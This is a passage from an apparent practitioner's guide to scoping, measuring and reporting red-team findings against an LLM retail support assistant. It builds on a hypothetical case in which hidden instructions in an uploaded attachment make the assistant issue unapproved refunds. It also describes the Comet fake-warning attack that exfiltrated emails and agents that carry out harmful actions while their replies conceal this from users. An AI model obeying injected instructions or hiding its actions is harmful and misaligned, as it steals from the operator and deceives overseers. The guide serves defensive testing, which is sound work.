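NIST has kept its control catalogue, SP 800-53, more current than SP 800-115. Scarfone and colleagues cite Revision 2 of the catalogue, while an August notice from NIST (2026) refers to Revision 5.2.0. Testers who sort findings by control family should therefore state which revision they used.

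Readers who want a NIST report outline may do better with SP 800-53A, a companion guide to assessing those controls. Pillitteri's abstract for Revision 5 describes guidance on building assessment plans and analysing the results. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 53A-E*, a compliance vendor's index to the guide, lists an appendix on penetration testing and another on what an assessment report must contain. Because SP 800-53A covers controls in general, testers would still have to adapt it for an attack like F-03.

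NIST is working on overlays for AI, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses, including LLM assistants and single agents. The retailer's system is both. Older documents call the project COSAiS. NIST renamed it in October 2026 after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

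So far NIST has released an outline of only one overlay, for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). NIST (2026) plans to include that material in two internal reports, 8605 and 8605A. The overlays for assistants and agents could give testers an agreed set of controls to cite for a finding like F-03. Until they appear, two competent teams could file the same finding under different control families.

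## AI-specific guidance: findings as measured rates

The assistant's output varies, so two equally careful testers who each try the attachment used in F-03 once could reach opposite conclusions, even if both fill in OWASP's fields correctly and keep a perfect log.

Newer guidance for AI systems deals with this by treating a finding as a rate. Testers repeat the attack and report how many runs succeeded.

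If the attachment's true success rate is 2 in 50, a tester who tries it once will miss it 24 times out of 25, and one who tries it ten times will still miss it about two times in three. A dishonest customer who opens 50 tickets has an 87% chance of getting at least one refund, assuming that earlier attempts don't affect later ones.

A single success is more informative than a single refusal because it proves that nothing in the system reliably prevents an unapproved refund. But it doesn't show how quickly the retailer could lose money. If 2 in 50 attempts succeed, a thief needs about 25 tickets to get each 200 dollars, and a support worker may well notice them. If 45 in 50 succeed, nearly every ticket produces a refund. The retailer might leave refunds running for a few days at the lower rate, but would probably switch them off within the hour at the higher one.

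Repeated runs also help to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. The assistant may sometimes wrongly refund a customer who attached a genuine receipt. If that happens in 2 of 50 runs, then 2 refunds in 50 runs with the rigged attachment are no evidence that the hidden instructions did anything. The testers also need to run the test with a harmless attachment and compare the two counts.

### OWASP's 2025 guide and the AI Exchange

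OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), a primer from its generative AI project that is separate from the WSTG, lists variable output among the main differences from conventional red teaming and warns that "a binary success/failure might not be enough". Testers should repeat each attack exactly to measure the system's randomness, and also with small changes in wording to see whether a defence blocks more than one phrasing.

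OWASP's guide says that one successful prompt injection may indicate a vulnerability, but advises further tests to see whether the injection succeeds consistently. As an example threshold, it suggests flagging a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it succeeds after 15 attempts. The guide doesn't explain the choice of 15, and it leaves guidance on thresholds for its metrics to a later edition.

The guide's reporting advice is more conventional. Each finding should document the test case, the evidence, the impact and specific recommendations for a fix. Organisations will probably define their own severity levels, but OWASP offers four as a starting point:

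- **Critical:** immediate safety or security risks that need immediate attention.
- **High:** significant ethical or operational impacts that need a rapid response.
- **Medium:** notable concerns that the owner can plan to fix.
- **Low:** minor issues to track.

The reporting advice does not include a success rate in either the contents of a finding or the severity levels, so a tester could follow all of it and still leave out the rate that the testing advice is meant to produce.

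OWASP fills this gap in the AI Exchange, its online reference on AI security. For tests of agents, OWASP advises testers to include reproduction steps and "observed reproduction rates" with each finding, and to list the threats they didn't test. It also recommends sending crafted tool calls straight to the code that controls access, without involving the model.

That last test would improve the report on F-03. Conventional payment code should accept or reject the same unapproved refund every time, so the testers can report that part as a yes or no. They need a rate only for how often the attachment makes the assistant request the refund. Separating the two also helps the developers, because they can fix the payment code for certain but can only make the model harder to trick.

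### The manual's eight phases

OWASP described its 2025 guide as the start of a series that would later cover practical procedures. By July 2026, OWASP had opened a draft manual for public comment, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the text. OWASP posted the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) on its site on October 20.

The version number stayed at 1.0 after the comment period on the July draft, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, the project's home page, shows no later version. Testers who cite the manual should therefore give the date as well as the version. They should also check the October text before relying on details of the draft, since OWASP's announcement doesn't list any changes.

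As NeuralTrust describes the draft, the work runs through eight phases:

1. **Planning and scoping.** The team sets objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees rules of engagement.
2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting.** Testers study the target's design and defences. They may be able to infer which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. **Surface mapping.** Testers chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, then match known threats to those points to make a test plan. The retailer's ticket attachments should appear on this map.
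4. **Exploitation.** Testers carry out the attacks, which include prompt injection, poisoned RAG documents and instructions hidden in images or audio.
5. **Persistence and escalation.** Testers check whether an attack can outlast one conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether it can lead to actions the system should not take.
6. **Post-exploitation and impact.** Testers establish what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread, and rate the severity on a consistent scale.
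7. **Evaluation and reporting.** Testers score the results and write them up.
8. **Post-engagement and remediation.** The team pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and adds successful attacks to the automated tests that run when developers change the software.

The reporting phase uses at least four measures, the simplest of which is the attack success rate. Recall is normally the share of real cases that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Recall and the false-positive rate could describe either the retailer's filters or the grader, which is the rule, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded. A grader that relied on the assistant's replies instead of the payment records could make the reported attack success rate too high.

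The fourth measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Researchers use it to evaluate models that write computer code, where one good answer out of ten may be enough for a programmer. For F-03, it measures the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. The same attachment can have a 4% success rate per attempt and an 87% chance of success within 50 attempts, so a report that gives either percentage without its label could badly mislead a reader.

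The draft tells testers to present the results to executives, engineers and compliance staff. NeuralTrust says the scoring lets results "hold up across model updates", but this applies more to the method than to the numbers, so the retailer would have to repeat the runs for F-03 whenever the provider replaced the model.

### Official guidance from Japan and the United States

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides red teaming into 15 steps, the last five of which cover reporting and repair. It differs from the American guides mainly in that two groups write two reports.

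The testers write a results report that gives the date and time of the test, the preconditions, the routes of attack and the list of scenarios. For each successful attack, it adds the attacker's aim, the actual inputs and responses, the risk to the system, and whether the operator noticed. The testers must also explain why they judged the attack successful. For F-03, they might cite the payment record. The testers then review the report with the system's managers to correct factual errors.

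Those managers write the final report. They estimate the effect on the business, the likelihood of a successful attack and the probable damage, and propose improvements. This makes sense for the retailer, whose managers know how many refunds they issue and how closely anyone checks them. But the people responsible for the assistant then write the version that senior management reads, and they may have an interest in making F-03 sound minor. A retailer that copies this arrangement should let the testers check the final report.

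In its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that testers attacking by hand use a proxy, a program placed between the tester and the system, to capture every attack input. It also recommends taking screenshots when an attack succeeds. The team later uses these records to repeat the attack and check the fix. However, the institute warns that the behaviour of language models is "not necessarily reproducible", and it doesn't list a success rate among the contents of the results report.

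A team without its own templates could start with the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), an annex with sample deliverables for each stage, including reporting. An additional supplement of examples is in Japanese.

NIST's recent work on AI evaluation deals more with measurement than with report layout. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by staff at the US AI Safety Institute, then NIST's unit for testing advanced AI, describes indirect prompt injection attacks on an agent in a simulated workplace. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. A team that stopped after one attempt would have understated the danger. The model dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

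NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. The same distinction applies to F-03. The 45 refunds in 50 runs measure how often one attachment works, and an attacker could write another that works more or less often.

### Objections to reporting rates

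The choice of attacks can change the measured success rate more than the system's security does. In the agent hijacking tests, the best attack already in the public test suite succeeded 11% of the time, while a new attack developed against the same model succeeded 81%. A retailer that saw only the 11% figure might have thought its agent was fairly safe.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare success rates that don't measure the same thing. In their hypothetical example, one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first method isn't necessarily better, even with a larger sample, because the researchers might have allowed it several attempts and the other only one. That would be like comparing survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on an old one.

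The grader can also spoil a comparison, because it is an imperfect judge of whether the system did something its owner considers unacceptable. Averages can hide differences between prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures and found that the average success rate on a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose.

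These are good reasons not to write "the assistant resists 96% of attacks" in a report, but weaker reasons to leave the rate out of F-03, where the claim would cover only one attachment, one configuration and a stated number of runs. F-03 is also easier to grade, because the payment records show whether money moved, whereas people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Testers can reasonably compare the rates before and after a fix if they use the same attack, number of attempts and grader. They should give each finding its own rate, since an average across all the attacks could hide the one that works.

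Repeated runs also cost money. Running each of 20 attacks 50 times means opening 1,000 tickets, and a person or a program has to grade each one. The testers could have used that time to look for another weakness. The rules of engagement may also limit the number of runs. If they allow only 20 refunds, an attack that works nine times in ten will reach that limit in about 22 runs.

Testers can reduce the work by concentrating on the most promising attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute has teams choose scenarios to fit their time and budget, then try individual prompts, often with automated tools, before building the promising ones into attacks on the whole system. Experts check the results by hand because the tools report many false successes. The retailer could give its testers a copy of the refund tool that records requests without issuing refunds, then have them confirm a few successes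 with the real tool.

Screening out attacks after three quick failures would eliminate an attack that works one time in 25 almost nine times out of ten. The testers should therefore report how many times they tried the attacks that failed, and spend more runs on those that could do serious harm. Extra precision often doesn't justify more runs, since the retailer would probably respond to F-03 the same way whether its measured rate was 80% or 90%.

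A harder objection is that a determined attacker needs only one success. If the assistant could send out the whole customer database, it would hardly matter whether the attack worked on the second attempt or the fiftieth. Executives might even use a low rate as an excuse to wait.

OWASP largely concedes this point in the AI Exchange. It warns against dismissing rare but high-impact outcomes just because testers seldom saw them, and tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attack. The retailer can still use the rate to estimate how many suspicious tickets its staff would have a chance to notice before the first loss, and engineers can compare the rate before and after a fix. The rate also helps estimate the loss from a 200-dollar refund that a thief can claim repeatedly. For a leak that nobody can reverse, the report should give the rate but not use it to lower the severity.

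### Five disagreements

A single report can combine much of this guidance, for instance by adding a success rate to OWASP's fields and attaching the log that NIST recommends. The three approaches conflict most over evidence and repair. Under the WSTG's format, an engineer could close F-03 after one failed replay, while a tester following the AI guidance would want many more attempts first. The table lists the five points on which the approaches differ.

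| Question | OWASP's WSTG | NIST SP 800-115 | AI-specific guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the report speak for? | The agreed scope, less any stated limitations, at one point in time | The systems in the approved plan, which readers can check against the log | The tested model version and configuration, with untested threats listed |
| What counts as evidence? | A description that lets engineers reproduce the weakness | A log of the testers' actions and a check for false positives | Reproduction steps and the number of successes in a stated number of runs |
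| How should testers rate a finding? | By likelihood and impact, from Informational to Critical | By risk, with a category and a root cause | By harm in context, with the success rate as one input and rare but severe outcomes taken seriously |
| What counts as fixed? | An updated status in a retest report | Completed tasks in the plan of action and milestones | A lower rate over repeated runs, and continued testing after later changes |
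| What should executives hear? | The main findings, their business consequences and how to prevent a recurrence | Results in a format suited to each recipient's role | The likely harm and how often the attack works, without a single safety percentage for the whole system |

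## Scope and limitations: how much of the system the report speaks for

Suppose the retailer's assistant also searches care guides from brands that sell through the site. Software adds these guides to the help articles that the assistant searches. The plan included the care guides, but the testers ran out of time before they could hide instructions in one.

Under OWASP's WSTG, the testers would list an untested route into the document store among the limitations, as a fact about the engagement. NIST SP 800-115 sets the boundaries beforehand in a signed plan, so a reader could compare the plan with the log and notice the omission. The OWASP AI Exchange goes further and treats the untested route as "a finding, not an assumption of safety".

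Listing the gap as a limitation or as a finding affects who hears about it. Limitations sit in the introduction and nobody has to act on them, while a finding has a number, a line in the summary table and usually somebody who must close it. If the gap is a finding, the head of support, who might never read the limitations, would learn that a brand might be able to do what the customer did in F-03.

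If a report lists a coverage gap as a finding, the risk level would be a guess, because the testers haven't shown that the gap does any harm. A consultancy could also pad its report with gaps that it could charge to test, and the list could be endless because no test covers everything. OWASP tells testers to define minimum coverage before they start, which helps with the last two problems. The retailer can treat a gap as a finding if the testers fell short of the agreed minimum, and leave deliberate exclusions under limitations. Writing "Not tested" in place of a risk level would stop readers from mistaking the gap for a proven weakness.

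### Identifying the target

Readers also need to know which assistant the testers attacked. A version number is often enough to identify a web application, but the assistant's behaviour depends on at least eight things, which different people can change at different times.

| Detail to record | Entry for the retailer | How a change can undo a result |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | The provider's version of 14 September 2026 | A retrained model may obey an attachment that the old one ignored, or the reverse |
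| System prompt | Version 31 | A new line telling the assistant to be generous may make refunds easier to obtain |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and maximum reply length | A different temperature can make a rare response common |
| Filters | Names, versions and rules | An attack may have failed only because of a filter that the retailer later switches off |
| Document store | Snapshot of 1 November | A new article may contain hostile instructions |
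| Tools and permissions | Order lookup, and refunds of up to 200 dollars | A limit of 2,000 dollars would make each theft ten times as costly |
| User roles | Two customer accounts | Staff accounts may have access to tools that customers lack |
| Environment and dates | Live website, 2 to 13 November | A test copy may lack the real filters or payment checks |

OWASP advises testers to send attacks through the application's interface instead of directly to the model, so that the filters can block them.

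For text such as the system prompt, developers can also record a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if a single character changes. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps a log for WhatsApp's message summaries that includes hashes of the prompts.

Very small changes to an attack can affect whether it works. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits tested Perplexity's AI browser. In one attack, the testers put a fake system warning on a web page to make the browser's assistant send them a user's emails. The attack worked when the warning contained accidental spelling mistakes, but after the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. This is one anecdote,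 and the post gives no number of attempts, so chance may explain part of the difference. It is still a good reason to keep the exact attachment used for F-03, including any typos.

When a provider doesn't offer dated versions of a model, the testers can record the model's name and the time of each run, then repeat one of the first day's attacks on the last day. If the attack works much more or less often, something in the table has probably changed without their knowledge.

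### Coverage by layer

For penetration tests of agents, OWASP's AI Exchange divides the system into four layers:

- **Reasoning:** how the model responds to its input, including injected instructions.
- **Tool execution:** the code that checks and carries out tool calls.
- **Infrastructure:** API controls, passwords and keys, and logs. Testers check whether a hijacked agent could alter its own logs.
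- **Communication between agents:** the messages that agents exchange, which an attacker might forge or change.

It divides a RAG system into five:

- **Ingestion:** the routes by which documents enter, and the software that reads them.
- **Indexing:** splitting documents into passages and storing them for search.
- **Retrieval:** choosing passages for a question, within the limits of what the user may see.
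- **Prompt assembly:** inserting those passages into the model's input.
- **Generation and output:** the reply, and any software that displays or uses it.

Each layer needs its own test. For ingestion, OWASP tells testers to submit a rigged document the same way a real one would be submitted, and to confirm that a search returns it before they examine the model's behavior. Pasting the same text into a prompt would bypass the software that reads the file. For retrieval, testers should search the index directly with different users' credentials. If one customer's search returns another's order, the system has failed, even if the model does not repeat the details.

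The retailer's assistant is both an agent and a RAG system, so its coverage table needs both sets of layers.

| Layer | Status | What the testers did | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Partly tested | 14 attack texts in the chat window and 6 in attachments | Conversations of more than ten messages |
| Tool execution | Tested | Sent unapproved refund requests through the model and directly to the payment code | Nothing in the plan |
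| Infrastructure | Partly tested | Attacked the login page and file store | Whether the assistant can alter its logs |
| Communication between agents | Not applicable | Confirmed that the retailer runs only one agent | Nothing, until the retailer adds another |
| Ingestion of attachments | Tested | Uploaded rigged files through the ticket form | Nothing in the plan |
| Ingestion of care guides | Untested | Nothing | Hidden instructions and malformed files from brands |
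| Indexing | Untested | Nothing | Whether deleted articles still appear in searches |
| Retrieval | Tested | Searched for one customer's orders with another's credentials | Nothing in the plan |
| Prompt assembly | Partly tested | Checked how the software marks attachment text | How it marks help articles |
| Generation and output | Partly tested | Checked replies for links and code that a browser would run | The screen on which staff read tickets |

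Ingestion has two rows because a single row marked "partly tested" would hide the one route that nobody tried. OWASP also asks for the depth of testing and the size of the test set, so the table includes counts of attack texts. The testers should explain that "tested" means they completed the planned attacks, not that the layer is secure.

A table of layers can still miss an attack that crosses several of them. F-03 begins with ingestion, passes through the model's reasoning and ends in tool execution. Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* describes a longer chain that began with misplaced trust in a language model and led to complete compromise of an application. For systems that can act, OWASP recommends planting a document in the store and checking whether it can trigger a tool call. The testers could add a row for each complete attack route.

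### Harmful or false output

The assistant might tell a customer that she can return a used mattress after a year. Testers disagree about whether such an answer belongs in a security report.

In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners reported four security issues in the train operator Eurostar's public chatbot. mldangelo, a developer of the open-source red-teaming tool Promptfoo, replied that most of them were not vulnerabilities. On this view, a vulnerability generally requires an attacker to cross a security boundary, such as the one between two users' accounts, and cause a demonstrated effect, such as data theft, so odd chatbot output alone would not qualify.

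Other firms use a broader definition. Abacus Group's *Large Language Model and Generative AI Penetration Testing Report* (2024) covers a system that answers questions about call transcripts. Its findings table lists "Large Language Model (LLM) Provides Unsafe Output" alongside outdated encryption settings and missing web security headers. In Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*, testers got past a content filter and made a bot give inaccurate information about drugs.

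The narrow definition is a poor fit for Kroll's case. Bakos Lang and colleagues regard filters of this sort as at best an extra defence, not a hard security boundary, so getting past one might not count under it, even though a patient who believed the bot could be harmed. But the definition does keep odd replies from crowding out findings like F-03.

OWASP takes a middle position and judges harmful output by its context, including how the owner has described the system to its audience and how easily users could find the same material elsewhere. Testers can set aside attacks whose results the owner would accept. The retailer might include false statements about refunds, prices and product safety in the scope, and exclude replies that are only rude or silly. If the retailer excludes all harmful output, the testers should say so in the limitations.

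### The provider's model

Putting "the model" on the exclusion list would, taken literally, exclude F-03, because that attack depends on how the model responds to an attachment. The retailer might want to exclude the model because it only rents it, can't repair it, and may not have permission to attack the provider's computers.

The scope can instead include the model's behaviour inside the assistant and exclude the provider's servers, training data and other customers. The testers then don't have to show that this model is unusually easy to trick. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe prompt injection as common to all large language models, and base their assessment of it largely on what the model can access. WhatsApp's summariser has no access to sensitive functions, so they rated an incorrect summary as the maximum impact, though they recorded a separate finding that someone who joins a conversation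 late might use an injection to extract the earlier messages. The same model connected to a refund tool would need a different assessment.

Exclusions for other suppliers' software need similar care. Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded all the outside software that the WhatsApp code depends on. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious flaw in this kind of software. The testers examined ExpressAI, a private chat service that used an outside library to read Word documents. By uploading a rigged document, they could make an AI model disappear from the list offered to users. The flaw was previously unknown, so ExpressVPN couldn't rely on a library update, and the testers recommended a protective change to ExpressVPN's own code.

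The retailer's assistant also reads uploaded files. Its testers don't need to audit every library, but the scope should cover third-party software as the assistant uses it.

### Offers that test only jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model break its safety rules, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. Some AI testing vendors test for little else. OWASP's buyer's guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (February 2026), aims to help organisations tell meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offers.

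Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the guide's warning signs, including stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that examine a model's output but ignore its tool calls. Better vendors test with multi-turn conversations, design attacks for the client's system and have a person verify the most severe findings.

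A seller that tried only jailbreaks would miss F-03, which needs an uploaded file. Kroll also describes testing a retailer's refund app that isn't a chatbot. Customers request a refund and upload an image of the receipt, so a list of chat prompts would be of little use.

The testers' tools also limit the scope. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the example of a red team at a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the building, but they look suspicious on a member trying to talk their way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test can give it a false sense of security.

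usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), a commentary from a German testing firm, praises the guide but finds it too narrow. The firm objects to OWASP's division between simple and advanced systems, because even a simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions. It also thinks the guide neglects the websites, APIs and access rules around the model. usd sells penetration tests, so it benefits if buyers want broader ones, but the flaw in ExpressAI's document reader supports its argument. The retailer could ask each seller to fill in the coverage table before it signs a contract.

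### What published reports disclose

Published work on three generative AI products differs widely in how precisely it describes the target.

| Product and source | Scope | Exclusions and limits | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message summaries (Bakos Lang and colleagues) | A list of components, including the system prompts, which the team examined mainly by reading source code | Other companies' services and outside software, with a warning that the code may differ at launch | Llama 3 8B Instruct for summaries, but only "internal" for the model that checks them |
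| ExpressAI (Heiderich and colleagues) | Five work packages, each with areas of focus, plus the test site's address and the names of source code archives | No list of exclusions | None |
| Comet browser (Trail of Bits) | AI browsing features, mapped across the user's computer and Perplexity's servers | None | None |

The entry for Comet comes from a blog post, and Perplexity may have received a fuller report. Firms and their clients also choose what to publish, so these three examples can't show what is typical.

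The WhatsApp report is the best model for the retailer. Bakos Lang and colleagues name a future change that would weaken their conclusions. If the service began to accept images, attackers might hide instructions in them and use the summaries to extract conversations. They can't use that route while the service accepts only text.

Heiderich and colleagues state precisely which code they examined. That suits a product that mainly promises privacy, which depends more on encryption than on the choice of model. But they record no prompt injection tests and list no exclusions, so a reader can't tell whether the client excluded these attacks from the test or the testers tried them and found nothing to report.

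Readers can't answer such questions from a general claim of good coverage. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes reviews of "selected aspects" of Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud system for AI features on phones. NCC Group notes that its coverage of a few components was limited but considers its coverage of everything in scope reasonable. A table like the retailer's would let readers judge whether that coverage was reasonable.

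Even a short entry can reveal a limit of the testing. Abacus Group, for example, lists one test account, with the role "User". With a single account, testers can hardly check whether one user can see another's data.

### A specimen limitations paragraph

Abacus Group warns that future changes to applications or infrastructure will alter the system's security, much as OWASP's "point in time" disclaimer does. This protects the testers, but it doesn't help the retailer recognise when the results have expired. The retailer's report could deal with this by naming the changes that should prompt a new test:

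> We tested the support assistant on the live website from 2 to 13 November 2026, using two customer accounts and no staff accounts. Appendix B lists the model version, system prompt, settings, filters, documents and tools in use on those dates. We ran out of time to test the care guides that brands supply, and we record this gap as finding F-08. We attacked the assistant only in English and in conversations of up to ten messages. The retailer switched off the refund tool on 9 November, after we reported F-03, and we did not try to get refunds after that. We tested how the provider's model behaves inside the assistant, but not the provider's own systems. The retailer should repeat the relevant tests if anything in Appendix B changes, or if the assistant gains a new tool or starts accepting voice messages. Where we report no weakness, we mean only that the attacks listed in Appendix C did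 not succeed.

Two customer accounts are enough to check whether one customer can see another's orders, but the testers had no staff accounts, so the results don't support conclusions about staff tools. Appendix B would hold the table of target details so that anyone repeating F-03 can check that they are attacking the same assistant.

The sentence on care guides gives the reason for the gap, which matters because the retailer can fix a lack of time by paying for another day of testing. Readers can use the finding number to locate the entry in the findings summary, where someone can take responsibility for it.

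The limits on language and conversation length show how deeply the testers looked. OWASP warns that safeguards that hold on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth or later, so an attacker who continues for longer than the testers did might succeed.

The date the retailer switched off the refund tool explains why the testers obtained no refunds after 9 November. The sentence about the provider shows that F-03 is in scope, but that the report offers no assurance about the provider's computers.

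The list of changes replaces the usual point-in-time wording with something the retailer can act on. It can't cover changes the provider doesn't announce, so the retailer would still need to repeat some tests on a schedule. The closing sentence limits the report's favorable findings to the attacks the testers tried.

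## Evidence: what counts as reproducible when outputs vary

Between 6 and 9 November, the retailer's testers uploaded the attachment from F-03 in 50 tickets. Six of them produced an unapproved refund. An engineer who opens one ticket to check the finding will probably see the assistant behave correctly.

Testers disagree about what proves a finding like this. It could be one confirmed refund, steps that an engineer can replay, or the measured rate of 6 in 50.

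The argument for accepting one refund as evidence is that it shows the attack is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are strict about how people use success rates, accept that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof" and need not measure anything. The retailer has lost 200 dollars even if the next attempt fails, and its payment code lacks an approval check regardless of the success rate.

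RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a practitioner's guide, sets a stricter standard. RockCyber dismisses a screenshot of one successful jailbreak as a demo and says that "a result you cannot reproduce is not a finding". It requires a record of at least the exact input, the version and configuration, the full output, the conditions of access and the type of harm.

That list doesn't include the number of attempts. An engineer who followed the steps for F-03 exactly would get no refund 88% of the time, and ten replays would all fail 28% of the time, so a strict reading of RockCyber's rule would let the engineer dismiss a real theft.

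In the AI Exchange, OWASP asks testers to report rates instead of a "single pass/fail". But a rate isn't enough by itself, because an engineer can't tell from "12%" what to upload, and the figure could come from a grader that mistakes a promise of a refund for a payment.

The single refund should come first because it is enough to justify the early warning that SP 800-115 recommends. To study the attack, the engineer then needs the steps and the success rate, which indicates how many times to repeat them. For a system like this, "reproducible" has to mean that a second tester repeating the runs on the same configuration gets a similar success rate, not the same reply every time.

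### Why the same attack gives different results

The most familiar cause of varying outputs is sampling, the partly random choice of each token. Replies from a rented model often vary even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes asking a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

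The difference comes from rounding. Language models compute with numbers of limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of terms for each token. To save time, the provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, so the model picks a different token and generates the rest of the output from different text.

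The calculation behind a tester's prompt therefore varies slightly with how many other people are using the provider's server at that moment. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the arithmetic routines with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 next-token choices that small models made when a text ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of the choices (0.19%), while running the same text alone twice changed none. Small rates add up over a long reply, and on a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions.

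The effect also depended on input length. For one model, batching changed nothing at 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, it changed more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16, but none in batches of 32. A tester who tried only the longer input would have wrongly concluded that the system's outputs were always reproducible.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run a model can also change its answers. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Attacks are probably most sensitive to it when the model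 is nearly undecided about how to respond.

Some APIs accept a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeat. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the sampling but not the arithmetic. Companies that run their own models can fix both. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang serving software that does this, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

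The retailer rents its model, so it can't turn on such a mode. Even if it could, the testers should use the mode only to help engineers replay a particular refund. Fifty runs with the same seed would produce the same result 50 times, so the measured rate would be either 0% or 100%. Testing at temperature zero has a similar drawback, because no customer uses the assistant at that setting.

Silent updates are harder to detect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a 2024 warning from OpenAI that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI offered a "system fingerprint" field to help customers track such changes. If a provider returns an identifier like this, the testers should save it with every run.

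Based on the Feynman experiment, the retailer's developers could also send the provider the same short factual question at temperature zero every day. If the opening words of the answer change and stay changed, the provider may have updated the model. This is only a hint, because the experiment's 102 matching tokens come from one prompt and one model.

The retailer's own documents change too. An edited help article can alter what the software adds to the model's input. A deleted article may remain in the search index or a cache, and OWASP advises testers to check that it has been removed from both. A record of the passages the software retrieved in each run is therefore stronger evidence than a dated copy of the help articles.

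### The evidence for one finding

The activity log in SP 800-115 is a reasonable place to start. The table fills in the log's seven minimum fields with evidence for F-03 from one of the six successful runs.

| Evidence | Field in SP 800-115's log | Entry for run 17 of F-03 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Date and time | 7 November 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:02:48 UTC |
| Tester | Assessor's name | The person who started the run |
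| Tester's machine | Assessment system identifier | The laptop's IP address, plus the customer account |
| Configuration record | Target system identifier, meant for an IP or hardware address | Appendix B, with any fingerprint the provider returned |
| Test software | Tool used | The script that opens a ticket and uploads a file |
| Exact input | Command executed | The ticket text and a hash of the attachment, with the file stored separately |
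| Conversation and tool-call trace | Comments, or a linked file | The extracted text, the retrieved passages, the refund call, the payment code's response and the assistant's reply |
| Grader and its rule | None | A script counts a success if the payment system records a refund without an employee's approval within ten minutes |
| Result | None | Success, one of 6 in 50 runs |
| Harmless control | None | The same receipt without the hidden text, which produced no refund |
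| Effect outside the model | None | The refund's record number and amount |

The log was designed for tests in which a tester types a command and sees whether it works, so it has no columns for the last four rows. Testers can add a column for each.

The trace has to include the tool calls because the assistant's reply may give no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. In the retailer's case, the assistant could issue an unapproved refund while replying politely about delivery times, and a tester who saved only the chat would record the attack as failed.

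The assistant can announce a refund without making one, so the evidence also needs to include the payment record. OWASP likewise prefers checking the affected system to scanning the model's output. The tester's and payment system's clocks need to agree, or staff may match a refund to the wrong test run.

Testers should write down what counts as a success before the first run. Suppose the assistant issues a refund but the payment processor rejects it for an unrelated reason. A tester who decides afterwards whether that counts can unintentionally raise or lower the success rate.

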